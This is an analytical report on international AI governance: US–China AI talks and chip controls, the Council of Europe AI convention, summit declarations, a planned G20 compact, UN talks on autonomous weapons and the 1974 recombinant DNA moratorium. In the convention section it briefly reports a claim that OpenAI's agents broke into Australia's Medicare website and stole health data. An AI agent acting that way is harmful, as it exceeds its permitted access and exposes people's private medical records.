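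Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent was more specific the next day, announcing that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation. In the more general Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control.

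Bessent's version would go further than the November 2024 statement in which Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would also have to decide which operations count as major and how much a person must do to count as involved.

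The incident channel made little visible progress at the summit. Its scope and operation remained unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN) gave 27 November as the confirmed date for the next round of the official dialogue. By early December, neither government seems to have published a result from that round or confirmed that it took place.

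### Bargaining with a state under embargo

Any treaty to limit the most capable models would need China's consent, and China is the main target of the chip controls. Some researchers think the controls could help obtain that consent. Ansari describes Haydn Belfield's proposal for a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which offers its members civilian nuclear technology and requires most of them to forgo nuclear weapons. Under Belfield's agreement, states that accepted limits and inspections would get access to advanced chips. The embargo would give the United States something to offer and states outside the agreement a reason to join. The ozone treaty's restrictions on trade with non-parties gave states a similar reason to join.

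The offer works only if China wants the chips and trusts that they will keep coming. The small number of H200 orders suggests that it doesn't want that chip very much, at least on the present terms. Its doubts about supply are understandable, since the American government restricted the H20, allowed it again and attached a price to it within five months. The seller can't recall chips if a buyer breaks the agreement after delivery, so it would need to stagger shipments or build some means of control into the chips.

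The opposing view is that the embargo destroys the trust a treaty would need. After the November rule, China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Global Times that the United States must take concrete steps to address the friction it had caused. More fundamentally, a government whose rival openly wants to keep it behind may see a treaty limiting AI as another way to do so. The embargo also gives China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, and the more China succeeds, the less the United States has to offer.

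The events of November only partly support the second view. Three days after the new controls, Xi met Trump and discussed AI safety but, by the Chinese account, did not raise chips. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, suggested that China saw good relations with Trump as its best chance of preventing further controls. So an embargo does not rule out talks, and fear of more controls may encourage them.

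But neither side has had to give up much in what they have agreed so far. A cap on training would be far harder for China to accept, because China is behind and a cap might lock in the American lead. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former American official, pointed out that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and thought September's modest results might be nearly all the two countries could agree to. The American government also has limits on what it will accept. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, insisted that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

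Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular exchanges between technical experts, without concessions from either side. That seems right for the incident channel, since both countries benefit from an early warning whatever happens to chip sales. Holding the AI talks within the trade negotiations makes it harder to keep the two issues separate, though it brings together the people who could trade chips for limits on AI. A serious bargain would probably require the United States to state what China would have to do for the controls to end, which it has avoided doing since 2022.

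### Dates

| Date | October 2022 chip controls | January 2025 global licensing rule | November 2026 data centre rule | US–China incident channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First formal proposal | 7 October 2022; no earlier public draft | 13 January 2025; no earlier public draft | Not known | September 2026 |
| Start of drafting or talks | Not known | Not known | Not known | September 2026; wider AI talks since November 2023 |
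| Adoption | 7 October 2022 | 13 January 2025 | 16 November 2026 | 25 September 2026 (agreement in principle) |
| Entry into force | 7 to 21 October 2022 | 13 January 2025 | 19 November 2026 | None |
| First day of enforceability | 7 to 21 October 2022 | None; due 15 May 2025, abandoned 13 May | 19 November 2026 | None |
| First enforcement action | Criminal charges by August 2025 | None | None known | None |

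The October 2022 controls had a lead time of at most two weeks, but prosecutors did not bring those charges until nearly three years later. The lead time for the incident channel has not ended, because neither government has accepted a duty that the other could enforce.

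## The Council of Europe convention and the summit declarations

The United States and China have accepted no legal duties to each other on AI, but a larger group of governments has written a treaty on it, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, prepared it to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention is the first binding international treaty on AI, but more than two years after the first states signed, it has still not taken effect because too few signatories have ratified it. Over the same period, governments have issued a series of AI declarations at summits. These have no legal force, but some have the support of both the United States and China.

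### Seven years without entry into force

In 2019 the Council of Europe set up a committee to study whether an AI treaty was feasible. In December 2021 the committee listed possible elements of a treaty. The member states' governments then told a successor committee to draft it, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024), and drafting began in 2022. The EU and eleven non-member states joined the talks, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia, but not China. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers.

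Ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024, and the United States, Britain, the EU and seven others signed it in Vilnius on 5 September. By June 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories: fifteen member states of the Council of Europe, the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru had helped negotiate it but had not signed.

The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If the fifth ratification came on 10 January, the treaty would take effect on 1 May.

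The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, two months after the European Parliament approved it by 455 votes to 101, as the Ukrainian site Sud.ua reported. This counts towards the five ratifications required, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, since the EU is not one. No EU country has signed separately, so those three will probably have to come from non-EU members such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine or Britain.

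The Dutch government's treaty register, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, showed only the EU's ratification on 23 October 2026, and no other seems to have followed by early December. Several websites nevertheless describe the treaty as in force. *Global Artificial Intelligence Treaty Ratification* (2026) claimed on 7 March 2026 that it had reached "a critical mass of ratifications". It had none then, and the European Parliament did not vote on it until 11 March. Even if four states had ratified the treaty on 24 October, it could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027.

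### What governments would have to do

The treaty places its duties on governments. Each party must ensure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must have measures on transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. Each must also give people a way to complain when an AI system violates their rights, and have a procedure for assessing risks, with tests before first use "where appropriate".

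A government has a lot of freedom in how it carries out the convention. Most of the duties are to "adopt or maintain" measures, and under the explanatory report these can be existing laws, administrative measures or even guidance without legal force. A country with good laws on data protection and discrimination might be able to ratify without passing any new ones.

The treaty treats public authorities and private companies differently. It applies directly to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a police force that uses face recognition and a contractor that runs the system for it. For companies acting on their own behalf, such as a bank that uses AI to decide on loans, Article 3 of the text published by the Council of Europe (2024) lets each government either apply the treaty's principles and duties or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks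 the companies create. The government must declare its choice by the time it ratifies the treaty, and may change it later.

The treaty does not cover national defence. Parties also do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, but these activities must still respect international law, including human rights law.

The treaty also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless the tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This wording suits the accidents of 2026 better than the EU AI Act's research exemption does. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the United Nations that OpenAI's agents had broken into his country's Medicare website and stolen health data, according to the Armenian news site mitk.am. A test that can expose medical records can interfere with the right to privacy, so the exemption would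 probably not apply. But Australia has not signed the treaty, and the United States has not ratified it.

Article 16 contains the treaty's only mention of a moratorium. Each party must assess the need for "a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each government decides which uses are incompatible, and it does not have to ban anything after the assessment. The article also concerns particular uses of AI, such as scoring citizens' behaviour, so it offers little support for a limit on training powerful models.

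A conference of the parties would discuss how the treaty is working and make recommendations. Each party would report to the conference within two years of joining and periodically after that, and would appoint an independent body at home to oversee compliance. Governments would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The treaty provides for no inspections, fines or court of its own. People in the Council of Europe's member states can still take their governments to the European Court of Human Rights, but only under the older European Convention on Human Rights. The AI treaty is fairly soft by Abbott and Snidal's measure, because its duties are vague and no outside body can enforce them. A party can also leave after about three months' notice.

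### Three declarations about private companies

Only three signatories have declared how they will deal with private companies. Norway will apply all the treaty's main principles and duties to them. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" and did not specify any. The EU will use the AI Act to apply the main principles and duties to companies that sell or use AI systems in the Union.

The declarations would have different consequences for the bank that uses AI to decide on loans. Norway's government would have to make sure that the treaty's rules on equality, complaints and risk assessment covered the bank. Ukraine's government would have to address the risks, but could choose almost any reasonable measure that fits the treaty's purpose. In the EU, the bank's duties would depend mainly on the AI Act, which the EU can amend. The EU ratified the treaty eight days after its negotiators agreed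 to postpone the Act's duties for high-risk systems, including those that assess credit, until December 2027. The treaty sets no deadline that would have prevented the postponement.

The other eighteen signatories, including the United States and Britain, had made no such declaration by October 2026. The treaty's effect on the largest AI developers therefore depends on choices their governments have not yet announced.

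### Are the exemptions a fair price for a wide treaty?

Supporters of the treaty can argue that its flexibility lets countries with very different legal systems join. Igor Filkov, North Macedonia's justice minister, welcomed this flexibility when his country signed in May 2026. According to the news site Meta.mk, he called the freedom to adapt measures to each state's own institutions crucial for effective implementation. The drafters also wanted the text to remain useful as technology changed, so they covered an AI system's whole life, from design to retirement, and set no technical thresholds that could become outdated.

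Governments could also make the duties more precise later. The treaty is a framework convention, which sets general duties and leaves room for further treaties, usually called protocols, to set specific ones. States used this method to protect the ozone layer. A protocol would normally bind only the states that joined it, so a reluctant party could not stop the rest. Amending the AI treaty itself would be much harder, because an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it.

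The main criticism is that the negotiators obtained wide support by exempting defence and security and by giving governments so much choice over how to treat private companies, which build almost all of the most capable models. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, links the treatment of public and private actors to the treaty's negotiation within the Council of Europe. Human rights law mostly places duties on states, so a human rights organisation would understandably start with public authorities. But this makes the treaty a poor fit for dangers that arise inside a private laboratory.

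So far the exemptions have done fairly little to bring states into the treaty. Six of the eleven outside states that negotiated it have not signed, and only one signatory has ratified it. These low numbers don't prove that even a loose text was too demanding, since ratification takes domestic work even when nobody objects. North Macedonia, for instance, still has to compare the treaty with its own laws. American ratification looks unlikely under President Trump, whose officials reject global governance of AI. China could join only by invitation after the treaty enters into force, and only with the consent of every existing party. A later protocol would therefore do little about frontier models unless it attracted states that the treaty itself has not.

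### Who signed the declarations

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, is best known for AI companies' safety commitments. China did not sign the ministers' statement there.

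The next two summits gave more attention to economic development and access to AI. China signed the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain declined to sign. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Michael Kratsios of the White House presented a programme to help other countries adopt American AI, according to the Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners*.

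The G20, a group of the world's largest economies, also took up AI. According to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*, the United States stayed away from the group's Johannesburg summit in November 2025 and did not join the declaration, which called for "human-centered" AI that serves development. But in September 2026, the United States persuaded every G20 member, including China and Russia, to endorse its own Carolina Principles. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reports that the principles advise governments to regulate AI sector by sector, avoid creating new AI regulators and consider the cost of delaying useful products. The G20's leaders were to consider the principles for formal adoption at their Florida summit that December.

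Later the same month, Finland and Norway presented a declaration on frontier AI at the United Nations. It called for human control over AI and proposed a system of global oversight. Twenty-two countries backed it, including Australia, but neither the United States nor Britain did.

| Declaration | Date | Who backed it | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China | |
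| Paris | February 2025 | China and others | United States, Britain |
| G20, Johannesburg | November 2025 | Most G20 members | United States |
| Carolina Principles | September 2026 | All G20 members | |
| Finland and Norway | September 2026 | 22 countries, including Australia | United States, Britain |

The two texts that both the United States and China supported called for very little action from either. The Bletchley declaration mostly recognised a problem, while the Carolina Principles advise against one possible government response to it. The Finnish and Norwegian text goes further, but it lacks the support of the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. These declarations can still prepare for stronger rules by giving governments a shared description of the risks, but none of them binds companies or governments.

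### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The United Nations has built two permanent forums that are open to far more countries than the summits were. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in a yearly report, but do not tell governments what to do. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting for governments, companies and others. The Assembly planned the first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's experts.

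Neither forum can make binding rules. The panel could still help governments negotiate a later treaty, because governments that trust the same evidence have less to argue about. That would depend on companies giving the experts enough information about their newest models, which the Assembly's resolution can't compel them to do.

### The planned Manchester compact

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced at the United Nations on 22 September 2026 that he would put AI "at the heart" of Britain's G20 presidency. He wants the group's leaders to agree on a "Manchester Compact" when they meet in that city on 27 and 28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims:

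- AI systems do what people want, and people can tell when something is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the Florida summit. *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (ABC Color, 2026) reports that Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups drew up principles for each country to carry out. That precedent is a reason to hope for quick progress, but most G20 countries already had bank regulators in 2008. Few have an agency with powers over frontier models, so they would have to grant those powers before carrying out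 a compact.

The plan also needs American and Chinese support. According to a Politico analysis retold by the Greek site enikos.gr, few people know what form the compact will take, and one senior figure familiar with the talks suggested starting with something like a coalition of the willing. A person familiar with the British government's thinking, quoted by mitk.am, said the government feared that signing formal agreements now could alienate the White House. The White House has told OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain until American testers have cleared them, which weakens Britain's claim to be a centre for testing.

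A country could meet the demand for independent checks through outside auditors or an existing testing institute, without creating a new regulator, so the demand need not conflict with the Carolina Principles. The White House Accord already provides for an external auditor at each company. A compact built on such auditors would have a better chance of American support, though it would leave open who acts when an auditor finds a serious fault.

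Rival international groups may make agreement harder. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026, and it soon had 37 members, mostly developing countries. The United States leads Pax Silica, a non-binding partnership on AI supply chains with 26 signatories. The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'* compares the two to Cold War blocs, but notes that some countries work with both sides and that Kazakhstan belongs to both groups.

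Britain intends to seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting could spare companies a British rule that later conflicts with an international one. But if the compact follows the 2008 model, it will have no legal force until each country acts, so Britain would probably need a statute anyway. The case for waiting seems weak, at least for incident reports. California took less than nine months to pass a law requiring them, and a country could later adjust such a duty to fit a common standard.

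### Dates

| Date | Council of Europe convention | Bletchley declaration | Carolina Principles | Manchester compact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First formal proposal | 2019 (feasibility work) | Not known | Not known | September 2026 |
| Start of drafting or talks | 2022 | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Adoption | 17 May 2024 | November 2023 | September 2026, by ministers | Planned for November 2027 |
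| Entry into force | None; 1 of 5 ratifications | No legal force | No legal force | None |
| First day of enforceability | None | None | None | None |
| First enforcement action | None | None | None | None |

The convention's lead time is already about seven years, or five if counted from the December 2021 paper on its possible contents. If the missing ratifications all arrived in December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

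## The talks on autonomous weapons since 2013

The Council of Europe's convention leaves out national defence, so it does not restrict AI in weapons. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons separately, in Geneva, since 2013 and still have no treaty. Once a person activates such a weapon, it selects and attacks a target without anyone approving the strike. The user may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a drone whose remote operator makes the decisions is not an autonomous weapon, and that some autonomous weapons use no AI.

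The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which states adopted in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. It is a framework convention whose five protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among other things. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They have sometimes agreed on strict limits, as in 1995, when they banned lasers designed to blind people, before armies had used them widely. But their newest protocol, on explosives left over from wars, dates from 2003.

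### From informal meetings to a draft text

In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, asked every government to declare a moratorium on autonomous weapons until there were international rules. That November the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed only to hold an informal meeting of experts, which took place in May 2014. Similar meetings followed in 2015 and 2016. The parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which began work in November 2017. Despite its name, the group consists of government delegations, and every party can take part.

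Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed in 2018 that the parties negotiate a binding treaty, but the parties did not reach consensus on this. In November 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, which have no legal force and prohibit nothing. The principles state, for example, that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them.

In 2023 the parties told the group to write the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so delegates could work on a text without deciding whether it would be binding. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, said it had met formally for 30 days in three years, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial transcript of a meeting in September 2026. Ten days a year is very little time, even with informal consultations in between,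 and this explains some of the delay. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

Supporters of a treaty also turned to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In 2023, 164 states backed a resolution on the urgent need to address the risks of these weapons, according to KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags*. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'* reports that in October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations, with five against and nine abstaining. Almost as many states backed the second resolution, though it asked for much more. However, the Assembly can't make the convention's parties negotiate.

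The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had set a deadline of 2026, which Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) describes as the deadline for starting negotiations. But his disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, quoted in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), said he had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of the year. Her version is more reliable because she works for him, but states missed the deadline either way.

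### One week under the consensus rule

By September 2026, 76 states wanted negotiations to begin, including 70 parties to the convention, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Those 70 were a majority of the 128 parties, but not a consensus.

The parties met for a five-day review conference on 16 November. Russia initially blocked the agenda by objecting to the participation of observers, including the EU and campaign groups. The main dispute was over a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the wording through the week. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and some of his account of the closed meetings is hearsay, but news reports confirm the outcome.

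| Time | What the parties would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
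| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate", by consensus, an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The majority made these concessions to win over Russia and the United States. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Treaty supporters could not outvote him, and if they had refused every weaker text, the expert group would have had no mandate for 2027.

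Under the decision of 21 November, the group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Nakamitsu said that a binding treaty was still possible. Løvold objects that Russia and the United States can each still veto one. Both are right, since the group can recommend a protocol but the parties would also have to adopt it by consensus.

The opponents could have let the others write a protocol and then declined to join it. They presumably objected because a protocol would still make their weapons harder to defend in public and to sell to countries that had joined.

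### Which weapons count as autonomous

The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the expert group (the GGE on LAWS), defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system counts even if an operator sets the type of target beforehand, so the definition would cover a drone sent to attack any tank it finds in a given area.

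Many drones in the war in Ukraine have AI that takes control for the last 500 metres of the approach, according to Mother Jones. If the operator has already picked the target, the definition of autonomous weapons probably doesn't cover these drones. A software update might be enough to make the same drone choose its own targets, so an inspector could not tell from the hardware whether a treaty applied.

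States have also argued over the word "lethal". Most wanted to delete it, while China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping it, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. The draft keeps the word but adds that a system still counts even if its users only injure people or destroy objects with it, so keeping the word makes little practical difference.

### How much control a person must have

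The draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under it, states should limit in advance the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, but a person would not have to approve each strike. For example, an operator might allow a drone to attack radar stations within ten kilometres for half an hour. States should also ensure that the system can't significantly change its own mission and that someone can deactivate it in time.

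Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose the form it takes. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) calls for "meaningful human control" and raises the concern that states at the talks have come to treat control as just a way of complying with existing law. If each army can decide what suits the context, it will be hard to show that any army has broken the rule.

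### Banning some weapons and restricting the rest

Most supporters of a treaty favour a two-tier approach, which would ban the autonomous weapons that nobody can use acceptably and restrict the rest. The draft would ban inherently indiscriminate weapons, and the use of weapons whose effects can't be anticipated and limited as the law requires. For other autonomous weapons, it provides for the control measures, along with testing, training and legal reviews. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, so the ban adds fairly little. Each state would review its own weapons and investigate its own incidents, without outside inspectors.

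The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the laws of war, wants a wider ban. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes prohibiting all autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not seriously endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects some of these weapons to reach police forces, armed groups and criminals.

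The ICRC would limit the targets of other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus carrying troops is a lawful target only while the army is using it. An autonomous weapon sent to destroy the bus might strike after the soldiers have got off and civilians have got on. This risk is much lower with a tank.

Earlier drafts contained a restriction of this sort, but it had disappeared by August 2026. Two diplomatic sources told the reporter Le Poidevin that the United States and Russia proposed further changes and deletions at the last session. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. The report the group adopted still describes the weapons and affirms that complying with the law requires human control.

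### Why military powers resist a treaty

Russia's delegate said in September that existing law was enough and that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. He also claimed that autonomous weapons could do less harm than other weapons. Campaigners suspect that Russia wants to avoid criticism over its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

The United States has argued in the talks that autonomy can make attacks more accurate and so spare civilians. It proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate" human judgement over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons. The US government objects to global governance of AI, including its military uses, and gave this as its reason for voting against a UN resolution on military AI in general, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions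 on Military Use of AI*.

Israel voted with Russia and the United States against the October 2026 resolution. Its delegates have long argued that existing law is sufficient and that autonomy may make weapons more precise.

China abstained. It supports developing rules under the convention, by consensus, and has said it would ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. But under its 2022 proposal, a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five listed features, including that nobody can stop it after activation. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would barely restrict China. The French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde described China's position to AFP as "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

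The claim about precision may be true of some weapons, and it would be a good argument against banning all of them. It is less persuasive against the two-tier proposal, which would let armies keep a predictable weapon that attacks tanks. It is more relevant to the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people, since an accurate machine might in theory kill fewer bystanders than a frightened soldier. However, nobody has shown that a machine can reliably recognise surrender.

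Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding treaty. Austria argues that without one, each government will interpret existing law in its own way and so weaken it. Not all of these countries are minor military powers. France, Germany and Pakistan were among the 44 sponsors of the United Nations' *Working paper* (2025), which Stop Killer Robots cites as evidence that states are ready to negotiate.

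### Leaving the consensus forum

Twice before, states that could not get a ban through the convention have negotiated a treaty outside it. In May 1996 the convention's parties tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban those designed to kill or injure people. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing governments to sign a ban in Ottawa by the end of 1997. These governments agreed on the text in September 1997, and 122 states signed it that December. The treaty entered into force on 1 March 1999.

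Norway used the same method after the parties could not agree in November 2006 to negotiate on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Governments adopted a ban in May 2008 and began signing it in Oslo that December. It took effect on 1 August 2010.

The landmine and cluster munitions bans were negotiated quickly because the organisers set the aim at the start and invited governments to join on those terms. The rules also allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. To take effect, the landmine ban needed 40 ratifications and the cluster munitions ban needed 30. Any states could supply them, whereas some treaties can't take effect until particular countries ratify.

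The drawback was that China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States joined neither treaty. Russia has used both kinds of weapon in Ukraine, and the United States has supplied both to the Ukrainian army. The treaties did change what their members do, and parties to the landmine ban have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines. But members can leave, and Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have withdrawn from the landmine ban because they fear Russia.

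In den Bosch warned in March 2026 that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the Geneva talks failed, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Stop Killer Robots points to a possible route within the convention. Under Article 8, any party can propose a protocol, and a conference to negotiate it must be called if a majority of the parties, currently 65, agree, so the 70 that wanted negotiations would be enough. However, the article also says that a conference adopts protocols in the same manner as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus, so an opponent could claim a veto over the final text.

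When consensus fails, states can also take a treaty to the General Assembly, which can adopt it by vote. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a treaty on the arms trade at a conference that required consensus, and the Assembly adopted the same text by vote within days. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020, so a power that stays out at first may join later.

If governments launched a separate process in January 2027 and matched the pace of the landmine ban, a treaty would be in force by about June 2029. At the pace of the cluster munitions ban, it would take until September 2030. A protocol that the convention's parties adopted in November 2028 could not bind anyone before May 2029, because it would need 20 ratifications and a six-month wait. The separate process is therefore not clearly faster on paper, but Russia and the United States could not stop it.

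The major powers' absence from a treaty would matter more for autonomous weapons than it did for landmines. Many smaller armies used mines, so a treaty among smaller states removed a large part of the problem. Several of the leading developers of autonomous weapons would stay outside a treaty, and their rivals might hesitate to give up weapons they could face in battle. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, warns that individuals and armed groups can easily buy or build some autonomous weapons. A treaty among willing states could still slow that spread by stopping its members from making or exporting the banned types.

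The one real benefit of staying in the convention is that Russia and the United States have at least accepted a common description of the weapons there. But thirteen years of consensus talks have placed no new legal limit on either country. If the parties can't agree on a binding protocol by 2028, supporters of a binding rule would lose little by leaving, and might gain one that binds most of the world's armies.

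### Dates

| Date | Autonomous weapons talks | Landmine ban (Ottawa) | Cluster munitions ban (Oslo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First formal proposal | November 2013 (mandate for discussions) | October 1996 | November 2006 |
| Start of drafting or talks | May 2014; draft text from 2024 | February 1997 | February 2007 |
| Adoption | None | 18 September 1997 | 30 May 2008 |
| Entry into force | None | 1 March 1999 | 1 August 2010 |
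| First day of enforceability | None | 1 March 1999, between the parties | 1 August 2010, between the parties |
| First enforcement action | None | No body has the task of punishing breaches | No body has the task of punishing breaches |

The talks on autonomous weapons have already taken thirteen years, or eight if counted from the 2018 proposal for a binding treaty. The landmine ban took about two years and five months, and the cluster munitions ban about three years and eight months.

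## Two earlier moratoria: recombinant DNA and nuclear tests

The moratorium on autonomous weapons that Christof Heyns requested in 2013 never came about, but scientists and governments had halted other dangerous work before. In 1974 molecular biologists stopped certain genetic engineering experiments for seven months, and the US government issued safety guidelines the year after they resumed. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958. That halt ended in 1961, and a 1963 treaty banned only some kinds of test.

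### The scientists' letter of July 1974

By the early 1970s, biologists could cut DNA at specific points, join pieces from different organisms and put this recombinant DNA into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. They mostly used *E. coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut. Some biologists worried that an altered bacterium might escape from a laboratory carrying a gene for a toxin, a gene for antibiotic resistance or a gene from a tumour virus. In *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Yi (2025) traces both the fear and the excitement about recombinant DNA to the experiments of two graduate students in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, some of which they abandoned.

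In June 1973, scientists at a conference in New Hampshire voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the risks. The academy appointed a panel under Berg. He and ten colleagues published their answer as a letter in *Science* on 26 July 1974. They asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of the research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international conference.

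Berg (2004) recalls in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that the halt was "universally observed", although many scientists objected to it. Nobody inspected the laboratories, so this means only that no breach became known. His claim is still plausible, because the halt was fairly easy to keep. Few laboratories could do the work, and most of them depended on NIH grants. The scientists who asked for the halt were delaying their own experiments. They had named particular experiments, so other research could continue. Everyone also knew that a conference would soon decide what came next.

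There was also little money at stake yet. Stanford and the University of California had applied for a patent on a key technique in 1974, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. The historian Matthew Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, writes that Berg was horrified to learn of the application a few weeks before the conference. If the news had become public then, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich.

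### What the Asilomar conference decided

The conference took place at Asilomar in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. It had 155 participants, 21 of them journalists, according to *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA* by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues. Participants attended by invitation and voted by a show of hands.

They agreed that most of the work could resume if its safeguards matched the estimated risk. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of risk. For minimal risks, ordinary laboratory hygiene was enough. For low risks, scientists had to stop sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth. Moderate risks required a laboratory with lower air pressure than its surroundings, so that air would not flow out, and high risks required air locks and showers. The riskier experiments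 also needed biological containment, meaning bacteria and viruses too weak to spread outside the laboratory.

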